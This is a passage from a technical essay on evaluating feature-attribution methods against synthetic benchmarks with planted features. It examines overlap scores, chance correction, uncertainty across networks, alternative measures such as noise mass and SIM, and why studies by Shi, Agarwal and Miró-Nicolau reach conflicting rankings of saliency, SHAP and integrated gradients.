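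A fixed cutoff makes scores especially hard to compare when the number of correct answers varies. Stanford NLP gives the example of a query with eight relevant documents, for which even a perfect search engine has a precision of only 0.4 in the top 20. A query with 20 relevant documents could reach a precision of 1 at the same cutoff, so an average over the two queries depends partly on how many relevant documents each has. Setting the cutoff for each query to its number of relevant documents gives every query a maximum precision of 1.

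Another cutoff can still be useful. Users like those Krishna and colleagues interviewed look mainly at the first few features, so a researcher who wants to know what they will see could report precision at 5. It needs a clear label because it measures something different from the overlap score.

The answer key can also list the wrong number of planted features. Suppose the data for formula 13 of Shi and colleagues follow the printed version, which has seven planted features, but the key lists eight. A perfect attribution of a perfect model would rank the seven planted features first, and a tie among the 101 unused features would decide eighth place. The expected score would be 0.88, and improving the method could not raise it.

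A similar loss occurs when the key is right but the model has learned only some of the planted features. If a network uses five of the eight and ignores everything else, a perfect attribution fills five places correctly and the other three at random, for an expected score of about 0.64. Lowering k to 5 after seeing which features the method found would be wrong, because it would guarantee a good result. Dropping weak features before training, based on their variance shares, avoids the problem without looking at any attributions.

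### Averaging over formulas

A benchmark with several formulas usually needs a summary, and the obvious choice is the mean of the scores. It can put methods in the wrong order when k differs. Suppose that two methods are tested on many datasets of two kinds, both with 10 noise features, and have these average scores:

| | 1 planted feature | 10 planted features | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.09 | 0.50 | |
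| Method A, overlap score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.650 |
| Method B, overlap score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Method A, corrected | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.435 |
| Method B, corrected | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

Method A has the higher raw mean, but Method B has the higher corrected mean. The correction gives more weight to Method B's lead of 0.15 on the second kind of dataset, because scores there have only half the usual range above chance.

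The same effect can distort comparisons between datasets with different numbers of noise features. With 10 planted features, going from 10 to 100 noise features lowers the chance level from 0.50 to 0.091. If a method's raw score drops from 0.80 to 0.70, its corrected score rises from 0.60 to 0.67. A plot of raw scores would show the method getting worse as noise features are added, even though its score is further above chance.

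In the standard setting of Shi and colleagues, with 100 noise features, the chance levels range only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the correction matters much less. How the formulas are weighted has a larger effect. The 15 formulas contain 60 planted features. The six formulas with a single planted feature contain 10% of these features but make up 40% of an equal-weight mean. Missing the one feature in y = a² lowers that mean by 0.067, ten times as much as missing one of the ten features in formula 15.

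Pooling the hits instead, by dividing their total by 60, gives every planted feature the same weight. A method that succeeds on all six single-feature formulas and finds half of the planted features in each of the others has a mean score of 0.70 and a pooled score of 0.55. The mean better reflects how well the method does on a typical formula in the collection, while the pooled score better reflects how likely it is to find a typical planted feature. Neither score shows that the method does well only when there is a single feature to find, but a table of scores by k would.

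With a single predictive feature, the score for any one example is also the least informative, because it can only be 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues report an average score of 0.138 for integrated gradients applied to a transformer, a type of neural network, on ten-channel audio recordings in which one channel carries a spoken command. The command channel therefore ranked first in roughly one recording out of seven. Chance is 0.1, and the score corrected for chance is 0.04. A few recordings would not be enough to distinguish this result from guessing.

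### How uncertain is the score?

The scores from 2,000 test rows are not independent trials if they all come from one trained network. If that network has overfitted a noise feature, the feature is likely to rank too high on many rows. Adding test rows gives a more precise estimate of this network's average score, but not of how often other networks would make the same mistake.

In a linear model, the slopes are the same on every row, so saliency produces the same ranking for all 2,000 rows. The standard error across rows is therefore exactly zero, even though the researcher has seen only one distinct ranking.

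Logistic regression behaves the same way, because moving to another row multiplies all the slopes by a common factor. On their credit dataset, Agarwal and colleagues report a feature agreement of 1.000 for saliency, with a standard error of 0.00 over 1,000 test rows of one pre-trained logistic regression. The score is correct for that model, but it is based on a single ranking. The standard errors that Krishna and colleagues give for their COMPAS network, at most 0.009, likewise measure variation between defendants, not how the score would change with a second network.

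For M networks with N explained rows each, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( σ_m²/M + σ_r²/(M·N) )

where σ_m is the standard deviation between networks and σ_r the standard deviation between rows within a network. Suppose that σ_m is 0.05 and σ_r is 0.2. The results for several designs are:

| Networks | Rows per network | Total rows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.050 |
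| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.012 |

Treating the rows in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 0.2/√2,000 = 0.0045, about eleven times too small. Cutting the rows per network from 2,000 to 100 barely increases the true standard error. Training more networks reduces it a great deal but takes more computing time, which is probably why published tests tend to have many rows and few networks.

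Each network should have its own dataset as well as its own random starting weights. Accidental correlations between noise features and the target depend on the training rows, so networks trained on the same rows tend to pick up the same wrong features. Changing only the starting weights would leave out this source of variation. Shi and colleagues repeat their experiments with five seeds, and anyone who copies the design should make sure the seed also controls the data.

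Five repetitions are enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. If a method's average scores on five new datasets are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.74 and the standard error is 0.051. With five values, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 0.60 to 0.88.

Comparisons between methods can be more precise than this suggests, because all the methods can explain the same networks. If a second method scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 on these datasets, its interval overlaps heavily with the first method's. But the first method's scores are higher by 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. These differences have a mean of 0.08 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.14, so the first method is probably better. Subtracting within each dataset removes the variation that comes from some datasets being harder than others.

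These intervals assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which fails for a global ranking with one planted feature. If the method ranks that feature first in all five datasets, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. But a method that succeeds only 55% of the time would also do so in about 5% of experiments. For such formulas, it is better to report the count, five hits in five datasets, with an interval for a proportion. Ruling out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence would take 29 datasets without a miss.

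## What the overlap score leaves out, and what to report beside it

Two methods with the same overlap score can give very different accounts of a model, however precisely the score is known. Suppose that a model computes

F(x) = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

and also receives three noise features, x₄ to x₆, which it ignores. On a row where every feature is 1, with a baseline of zeros, the correct contributions are 6, −3 and 1. Two imaginary methods return:

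| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 5.6 | −3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 1.0 |

Both methods rank the three planted features above all the noise, so both have an overlap score of 1. Method A is nearly right. Method B reverses the order of the planted features, gets the sign of x₂ wrong and gives 40% of its total attribution to noise. Other measures do separate the two, though some do so in the wrong direction. The last column applies each measure to the correct contributions themselves:

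| Measure | Method A | Method B | Correct contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, all features | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, planted features | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Noise mass (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Similarity (SIM) | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1 |
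| Soft precision | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Soft recall | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Area under the ROC or precision-recall curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Order and sign

People who use attributions care about more than which features rank highest. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 18 also paid close attention to the order of the top features and 19 to their signs. One described a loan denial with two attributions, one showing bankruptcy as counting towards the denial and the other showing it as counting against.

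Three of the measures Krishna and colleagues defined for comparing two methods are stricter versions of the overlap score. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same position in both top-k lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it is in both lists with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. All three divide the count by k. Agarwal and colleagues use them to compare a method with an answer key.

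Rank agreement is erratic because it depends on exact positions. Method B gets 0.33 only because reversing a list of three leaves the middle item in place. If one noise feature is placed at the top of an otherwise perfect ranking, every planted feature moves down a place and rank agreement falls to 0.

With d features, a random ranking has an expected rank agreement of 1/d, since each feature has a 1/d chance of landing in its correct position. For the credit dataset, which has 23 features, this is 0.043, and Agarwal and colleagues measured 0.046 for random rankings. SHAP scored only 0.029, although its overlap with the key was better than random. LIME scored 0.910 for overlap and 0.682 for rank agreement, so about a quarter of the features it correctly placed near the top were in the wrong position.

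Spearman's rank correlation gives partial credit when a feature's position is close but not exact. It is the Pearson correlation between the features' positions in two rankings, where tied features each get the average of the positions they occupy. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Applied to all features, it has a serious flaw in this setting. The noise features all tie at zero in the answer key, while most methods give them slightly different values. Method A therefore gets 0.94 for a ranking without a single mistake. If t noise features tie in the key and the method returns no ties, the highest possible correlation is

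√(1 − (t³ − t) / (d³ − d))

With 10 planted and 100 noise features, the limit is 0.50. With one planted feature, it is 0.17, so even a perfect ranking would look almost unrelated to the truth.

Computing the correlation over the planted features alone avoids this problem. It also shows the reversed order in Method B, which the correlation over all features mostly hides. Similarly, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports Spearman correlations with known causal effects both for all features and for root nodes only (features that no other feature causes). A correlation over planted features needs at least four or five of them to be informative, since with two it can only be 1 or −1.

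Checking the signs of attributions requires an answer key that defines contributions the same way the method does. If x₂ were −1 in the example, its slope would still be −3, but its contribution relative to zero would be +3. Saliency has no signs to check because it takes absolute values.

A method can find the right features and still get their signs wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on their hand-built image classifier. DeepSHAP passed their test when they ignored signs but failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately, because it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

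### Size and noise

The overlap score gives equal weight to a dominant planted feature and a negligible one. In the example, replacing either x₁ or x₃ with a noise feature in the top three lowers the score by a third, although x₁ has six times the effect of x₃. In formula 13 with clipped inputs, missing the feature that supplies 83% of the variance lowers the score by one eighth, the same as missing the one that supplies 0.4%.

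A simple remedy is to weight each planted feature by its true size. A top three without x₁ then scores 0.4, and one without x₃ scores 0.9.

Noise mass measures how much of the total attribution goes to features that do nothing:

noise mass = Σ |aᵢ| over noise features / Σ |aᵢ| over all features

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses the term "relevance mass accuracy" for 1 minus the noise mass, and computes it from positive values only. If signed values are summed instead, positive and negative errors cancel. Method B's noise attributions would then add up to 1.6 − 1.4 + 1.0 = 1.2 out of a total of 7.2, giving a noise mass of 17% instead of 40%.

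Many small attributions can add up to a large noise mass. If one planted feature has an attribution of 1 and each of 100 noise features has 0.01, the noise features receive half of the total, even though the planted feature's attribution is 100 times as large as any other. A method that gives every feature the same attribution has a noise mass of (d − k)/d, or 0.99 in this case, so results from datasets with different numbers of noise features are not directly comparable.

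Transforming the attributions can also easily lower the noise mass without adding any information about the model. Squaring Method B's attributions leaves their order unchanged but reduces its noise mass from 0.40 to 0.31. A method that exaggerates large attributions therefore has an advantage on this measure.

To check all the sizes at once, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a similarity measure, SIM, that comes from research on where people look in images. Dividing each vector of absolute attributions by its total gives shares eᵢ for the method and gᵢ for the answer key, and

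SIM = Σ min(eᵢ, gᵢ)

Method A's SIM is 0.56 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.95. Method B's is 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.48, because excess attribution to x₃ adds nothing to the score. Squaring doesn't help here, since it would make correct shares wrong. However, SIM depends on agreeing what the correct sizes are, and these differ between slopes and contributions, so it is best for comparing methods that estimate the same quantity.

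Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by turning precision and recall into sums:

soft precision = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ|

soft recall = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |gⱼ|

Here gⱼ is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 for any other, and the attributions are scaled between −1 and 1. With this 0/1 key, soft precision equals 1 minus the noise mass.

Soft recall can mislead when the planted features differ in strength. Dividing the correct contributions by the largest gives 1, 0.5 and 0.17, which add up to 1.67 out of a possible 3, so the correct attribution gets a soft recall of only 0.56. Method B gets 0.91 because its three planted features have nearly equal attributions. Soft F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.72 for Method B and 0.71 for the correct attribution. Soft recall suits the original test, where every relevant pixel matters equally by design, but not a regression formula with strong and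 weak terms.

### Scoring without a cutoff

The overlap score requires knowing k, the number of planted features, and it penalizes a planted feature ranked just below the cutoff as much as one ranked last. Two other measures use the whole ranking. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen planted feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature. In the previous section's example with eight features, the planted features ranked first, second and fourth. Of the 3 · 5 = 15 pairs of one planted and one noise feature, one is in the wrong order, so the area is 14/15 = 0.93. If the planted feature in fourth place were last instead, five pairs would be in the wrong order and the area would be 10/15 = 0.67.

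The precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall as the cutoff moves down the list. A common summary of it, average precision, is the mean of the precision at each position where a planted feature appears:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92

With the last planted feature in eighth place, it falls to (1 + 1 + 3/8) / 3 = 0.79.

When noise features far outnumber planted ones, the ROC area overstates how well a method ranks the planted features. If the only planted feature among 101 ranks sixth, the area is 0.95, because 95 of the 100 noise features rank below it. Average precision is 1/6, or 0.17, which better reflects what a user who reads the first few features would see. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the precision-recall curve because the relevant points in its data are sparse. It joins the points of the curve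 with straight lines, which gives slightly different values from average precision.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package for time series that computes both areas, with an option to remove the effect of how common the relevant points are. The package also computes relevance mass accuracy and the overlap score, so one run can report all four.

Both curve-based measures give Method A and Method B a score of 1, since neither method ranks a noise feature above a planted one. These measures don't need a cutoff, but they still require a list of the planted features. On real data, nobody knows which features are predictive or how many there are, so a user who reads the top five features is guessing at k.

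For a regression benchmark, average precision and noise mass are the most useful additions to the overlap score, because they require only the list of planted features as ground truth. The Spearman correlation across those features is also worth reporting when the formula has several of clearly different strength.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

Katakam reports three of these measures side by side, but for classifiers rather than regression models. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula computes a score for each class from the first five or six features, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The other features are noise. Katakam ran the test with four random seeds, each with its own dataset and network.

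The benchmark compares four established methods with Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG, which modifies gradient times input. It first computes the average gradient outer product over the training rows:

M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score for one row. The directions in which M is large are the combinations of features that affect the score most across the training data. AGOP-IxG keeps the directions with more than 1% of the strength of the largest, and uses the resulting matrix M_K to filter the gradient of the row in question:

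aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · (M_K g)ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the mean of feature i. The filter is meant to remove the faint slopes that a network picks up by accident.

In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of the same five features, so k = 5. The correct attribution for a feature is the size of its weight for the class times its distance from the mean, divided by the total for the row. The results were:

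| Method | Spearman | Top-k precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |

LIME has the highest top-k precision, the overlap score used here, but it assigns 17.2% of its attribution to noise features, which have no effect on the target, compared with 6.6% for AGOP-IxG. LIME's 17.2% is spread across 15 noise features, so each receives only about 1.1%. The five planted features average 16.6% each and therefore still usually rank first.

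LIME's lead in precision is 0.020, which is smaller than either method's standard deviation across seeds (0.051 for LIME and 0.040 for AGOP-IxG). The difference in noise mass is more than ten times either method's standard deviation. Noise mass is therefore the only one of the three measures that clearly separates the top two methods on this task, but it is also the one that AGOP-IxG's filter most directly targets.

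The Spearman values look mediocre mainly because of ties. Of the 20 features, 15 are noise and tied at zero in the ground truth, so a method that returns no ties can reach at most 0.76. AGOP-IxG and LIME are both close to that limit.

### A top six with only three or four correct features

The two nonlinear tasks produced much lower precision:

| Method | Sparse task, top-k precision | Sparse task, noise mass | Interaction task, top-k precision | Interaction task, noise mass |
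|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.514 | 0.244 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.515 | 0.409 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.441 | 0.453 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.440 | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.423 | 0.619 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

Part of the reason may be the choice of k. The interaction task numbers its features from 0 and uses these class scores:

s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂

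s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅

s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

Together the formulas use six features, and Katakam sets k to 6. But the answer key differs from row to row, and it appears to come from the score of one class, as in the linear task. The first two scores use three features each, and the third uses four. For a row in the first class, the 17 features that s₀ doesn't use have a true attribution of exactly zero, but three of them must still fill the last three places in the true top six.

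This is an inference from the published formulas. Katakam states no rule for breaking the ties and links to no code, so it is unclear which features fill those places. The choice matters a great deal. Take a method that always ranks the features of the row's own class first and the other planted features next. This is as good a ranking as anyone could ask for, and it would score:

| How the answer key breaks ties | First two classes | Third class | Average if classes are equally common |
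|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest column first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At random | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Highest column first | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

In the first case, the other planted features fill the empty places because they occupy the first columns, while in the last case pure noise features fill them. With random ties, the method finds the three correct features of the first class and, on average, 3 · 3/17 = 0.53 of the three arbitrary ones, for an average score of 3.53/6 = 0.59.

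A perfect attribution could also score 1 under any fixed rule if it returned exact zeros and the same sorting routine broke its ties, but trained networks rarely produce exact zeros. A method that ranks the class's own features first and the rest in random order averages 0.59 for the first two classes and 0.71 for the third, whichever rule the key follows.

The best published score on this task, 0.521, is therefore about half of what a good ranking would get if the lowest columns come first, but 94% of it if the highest columns do. The sparse task has the same problem because k = 5 and the class scores use only two or three features. With the highest columns first, a good ranking would score between 0.4 and 0.6 there, depending on the class. AGOP-IxG and SHAP, at 0.514 and 0.515, may be nearly tied because both are near the ceiling.

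The noise masses are ambiguous too. Katakam defines noise features as those with a true attribution of zero. Taken literally, this includes planted features that the row's class doesn't use, so some of the attribution counted as noise may be on planted features. This ambiguity doesn't affect the linear task, where every class uses all five planted features.

Giving those features some credit may even be correct. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore determines only the differences between scores. A network could predict perfectly with

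s₀ − (s₀ + s₁ + s₂)/3

as its score for the first class, and this expression depends on all six features. There is a hint that the networks did something similar. In the linear task, AGOP-IxG kept only two directions in the one run for which Katakam gives the number. Three unrelated sets of class weights would normally span three directions, but they span only two after subtracting their average. The third direction might also have been too weak to pass the 1% threshold, so this is suggestive at best.

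Setting k for each row to the number of features with nonzero true attribution would solve the tie problem but not the second problem. A regression model avoids both because it has a single output and a single formula. This is a good reason to prefer regression for this kind of test.

### What a perfect ranking does not say about changing a feature

Even an attribution with the right features, order and sizes may not tell a user what happens if a feature changes. Consider a model with one feature,

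F(x) = x² − x

on data where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. At x = 1 the prediction is 0, while the average prediction is 0.75. SHAP therefore gives x an attribution of −0.75. A user might conclude that raising x lowers the prediction, but the slope at that point is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x increases it. Adding any number of unused features to the model would leave x at the top of the ranking, with an overlap score of 1.

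Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that such cases are common. They study models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and the data above, the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which is 31% of the time.

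Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

By the theorem, if a class of models is flexible enough, nobody can use such an attribution to distinguish between two kinds of behaviour near a row, such as rising and falling, better than by guessing. The proof involves fixing the model's behaviour near the row and changing it elsewhere, in the region where the baseline lies. Because the attribution depends on the baseline, these changes can produce any attribution. A model that rises near the row can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

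This result covers the worst case over all models in the class, and the methods may do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

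None of this contradicts a high overlap score, which answers a different question. For questions about changing a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They give a formula for how often n random trials detect that a model responds to one feature:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a 92% chance of detection. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. On synthetic data, a researcher can run the single-feature test on each planted feature and report how often the sign of the attribution matches the direction the prediction moves.

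## What the benchmarks found, and why they favour different methods

Plain gradients score perfectly in one published benchmark, but in another their correlation with the true attributions is about zero. Neither result is a mistake. They conflict mostly because the studies define the right answer differently, and partly because of software settings that few readers would notice.

### Saliency's lead on the planted formulas

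Shi and colleagues compared saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and feature ablation on their 15 formulas, using a baseline of zeros for the methods that need one. By default, they trained the network with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then changed one factor at a time: the number of noise features, the number of rows, the label noise, the optimiser, the width and depth of the network, the learning rate or the dropout rate. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and published the results as plots.

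Saliency consistently had the highest overlap score. With a few exceptions, such as ablation when the dropout rate changed, all four methods scored higher when the network fit better. The fit improved with more rows, deeper networks, higher learning rates and more dropout, and got worse with more noise features, more label noise and wider networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra units in a wide layer memorise the noise features. Changing one factor at a time can't show whether a wide network would do better with more rows or more dropout, so the result doesn't mean that narrow networks are better in general.

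Saliency also needed the least memory and time, while integrated gradients needed far more of both. The researchers concluded that saliency, the simplest of the four methods, was the best choice overall.

Some of saliency's lead could be simple arithmetic, as in the earlier example of a network that had learned y = x₀² with faint slopes along the noise features. The table extends that example to all six single-feature formulas, with clipped inputs and a slope of 0.05 along each of the 100 noise features. At least one noise feature is almost always at −1 or 1, so the largest noise contribution is also 0.05. The planted feature loses first place whenever its own slope (for saliency) or its contribution relative to zero (for integrated gradients and ablation) is smaller than that:

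| Formula | Rows lost, saliency | Rows lost, integrated gradients or ablation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0% | 7% |
| a² | 3% | 30% |
| 2/(a² + 1) − 1 | 2% | 22% |
| sin(a) | 0% | 7% |
| exp(a) − 1.5 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 log(a² + 1) − 1 | 2% | 22% |
| Average | 1% | 16% |

With row-by-row ranking, saliency scores 0.99 and the other two methods score 0.84. Averaging over rows first would again remove the gap.

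Real networks are less regular than this, and steep ripples along a noise feature would lower saliency's score more than the other methods' scores. Saliency's lead in trained networks therefore shows that any such ripples in these experiments were too weak to cancel its advantage.

### The opposite order when sizes count

The same paper's appendix reports the opposite result. Shi and colleagues used their uniform score to compare the sizes of the attributions with true values they computed from the formulas. Integrated gradients came closest, followed by ablation, and saliency did worst.

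The comparison scored each method against its own target. For saliency, the target was the slope of the formula. For ablation, it was the change in the formula's output when a feature is reset to zero. For integrated gradients, it was the sum of many small changes along the line from the baseline to the row. Saliency returns the network's exact slope, so its low score means that the network's slopes differ from the formula's.

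That is what one would expect, because training penalises errors in the output and ignores errors in the slope. Take a network that has learned a² with a small ripple:

F(a) = a² + 0.01 sin(20a)

The ripple never changes a prediction by more than 0.01. At a = 0.5, ablation gives 0.245 instead of the true 0.25, an error of 2%, while the slope is 0.83 instead of 1, an error of 17%. The planted feature still ranks first because its slope is far above a noise slope of 0.05, so a method can produce the best ranking even when it is the worst at estimating its own quantity.

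### Audio channels and image patches

Shi and colleagues published exact scores for their ten-channel audio recordings, where chance is 0.1. The task is classification rather than regression, because the network has to recognise which of 35 commands someone speaks in the one planted channel. The following scores are for recordings in which the other nine channels contain animal sounds from a rainforest:

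| Network | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 82.5% | 0.721 | 0.427 | 0.561 | 0.337 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory) | 76.1% | 0.810 | 0.772 | 0.546 | 0.439 |
| Simple recurrent network | 63.2% | 0.644 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.340 |
| Transformer | 25.8% | 0.513 | 0.315 | 0.373 | 0.193 |

Saliency ranks first and integrated gradients last for all four networks, and the same is true when the nine channels contain random noise. Attribution scores are less closely related to model fit here. The convolutional network is the most accurate, but every method except ablation scores higher on the LSTM.

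Shi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why integrated gradients performed poorly. The baseline of zeros may introduce a bias, and the straight line from the baseline to the recording may pass through inputs unlike any real sound. The researchers also approximated the average slope with only ten steps. Loudness may matter too. A spoken word fills part of a one-second clip and leaves the rest nearly silent, while a background sound can last the whole second. The researchers scaled every channel to lie between −1 and 1, which limits the peaks but does not equalise the average volume. A method that multiplies slopes by values would then favour the louder channels. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do by matching the volumes.

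The set-up of the image experiments probably decided one comparison. The network had to classify a small picture pasted onto a photograph of a flower. When the picture was always in the centre, ablation beat saliency on five of the six networks that learned the task. For ablation, Shi and colleagues divided each image into 49 squares, each the size of the pasted picture. A centred picture coincides with the middle square, so ablation only had to pick that square to find the right region. Shi and colleagues suggest instead that ablating whole patches works better on structured backgrounds.

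When the picture was placed at random, no grid square fitted it exactly, and always picking the best-fitting square would give an average intersection over union of about 0.41. Ablation scored 0.38 to 0.42 on the four convolutional networks that learned the task, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when the pictures were centred. Ablation was therefore about as good as the grid allowed in both cases, so saliency's higher score on the randomly placed pictures is little evidence of which method describes the network better.

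### Answer keys made of slopes

The highest scores for gradients come from Agarwal and colleagues. HELOC is their credit dataset, in which the model predicts whether homeowners will repay a line of credit. The other two datasets in the table are the census data and a heart study from Framingham. The scores for feature agreement, averaged over 1,000 test rows (or all of them, if there are fewer), were:

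| Method | HELOC | Census income | Framingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.971 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.359 | 0.472 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 | 0.475 |
| Random ranking | 0.149 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

On HELOC, SHAP scores barely better than guessing because it defines importance differently from the answer key. The model is a logistic regression, and the key is its list of coefficients, w. The model's gradients are proportional to w in every row, so they always reproduce the key's ranking. SHAP instead estimates wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is close to zero when a feature's value is near average, even if its coefficient is large. A flawless implementation of SHAP would therefore also have a low score.

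The overlap between two rankings is the same whichever one is used as the answer key. On HELOC, the gradients match the coefficients perfectly, so SHAP's overlap with either is 0.195. If the researchers had used SHAP's values as the answer key, with the same data, model and attributions, SHAP would have scored 1.000 and gradients 0.195.

The perfect score for integrated gradients depends on a setting called multiply_by_inputs, which Agarwal and colleagues turned off. The method then gave the average slope without multiplying it by the distance from the baseline. With that multiplication and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients ranks the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and it would have scored 0.205 on HELOC. Readers who see a score of 1.000 for integrated gradients will probably assume it refers to the usual version of the method.

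The benchmark's other measure of faithfulness also favours methods that rank features by slope, so it isn't independent support for gradients. It adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the prediction moves. On HELOC the change was 0.076 for gradients, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for a random ranking. When equally large noise is added to each feature of a linear model, the features with the largest coefficients move the prediction most.

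Even on the synthetic dataset with planted features, the published answer key appears to be the logistic regression's coefficients. Gradients scored 1.000 on that dataset, which would have been impossible for a logistic regression if each of the ten clusters had a different key.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also found gradients far ahead, with a key that looks quite different. Their tabular dataset has three features, each with a value of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The label is positive if

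0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict this label. To get the true importance of a feature in a given row, they lowered the feature by one step and recorded the change in the trained network's output:

gᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ lowered by 0.01)

This design has real advantages. The key describes the model rather than the data, needs no baseline, and never creates an input from outside the grid. The results, on the similarity measure SIM, were:

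| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.980 |
| LORE (fits a decision tree around the row) | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

A change in output over a step of 1/100 is almost exactly the slope divided by 100, and the division cancels when SIM converts the attributions to shares. The key is therefore nearly a gradient. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model outputs the weighted sum itself, without the threshold, and take the row (0.9, 0.4, 0.4):

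| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key: change over one step | 21% | 53% | 26% | 1 |
| Gradient | 20% | 53% | 27% | 0.99 |
| Contribution relative to zero | 69% | 21% | 10% | 0.52 |

The first feature contributes most of the output, but the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in the feature there barely changes the output. A method that computes contributions perfectly would have a similarity of only about 0.5.

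The step size determines which kind of method scores best. With only two levels, 0 and 1, lowering a feature from 1 by one step would set it to 0, so the key would be identical to ablation with a baseline of zeros, and ablation would get a perfect score. With one hundred levels, the step is small enough that the key is close to a gradient.

The same study's image results support this reading. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of birds and removed a whole part, such as the wings, to measure its importance. With this larger intervention, the lead disappeared. Gradients scored 0.378, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both scored 0.380. These scores are low and vary widely between images, so they don't establish a new best method.

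LIME's opposite results in the two studies probably also come from its settings. Agarwal and colleagues set it to sample small random changes around each row, so it estimated slopes, and it scored above 0.9 against an answer key of slopes. It came last in the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who set it to replace features with 0, which brings it closer to estimating contributions.

### Answer keys made of contributions

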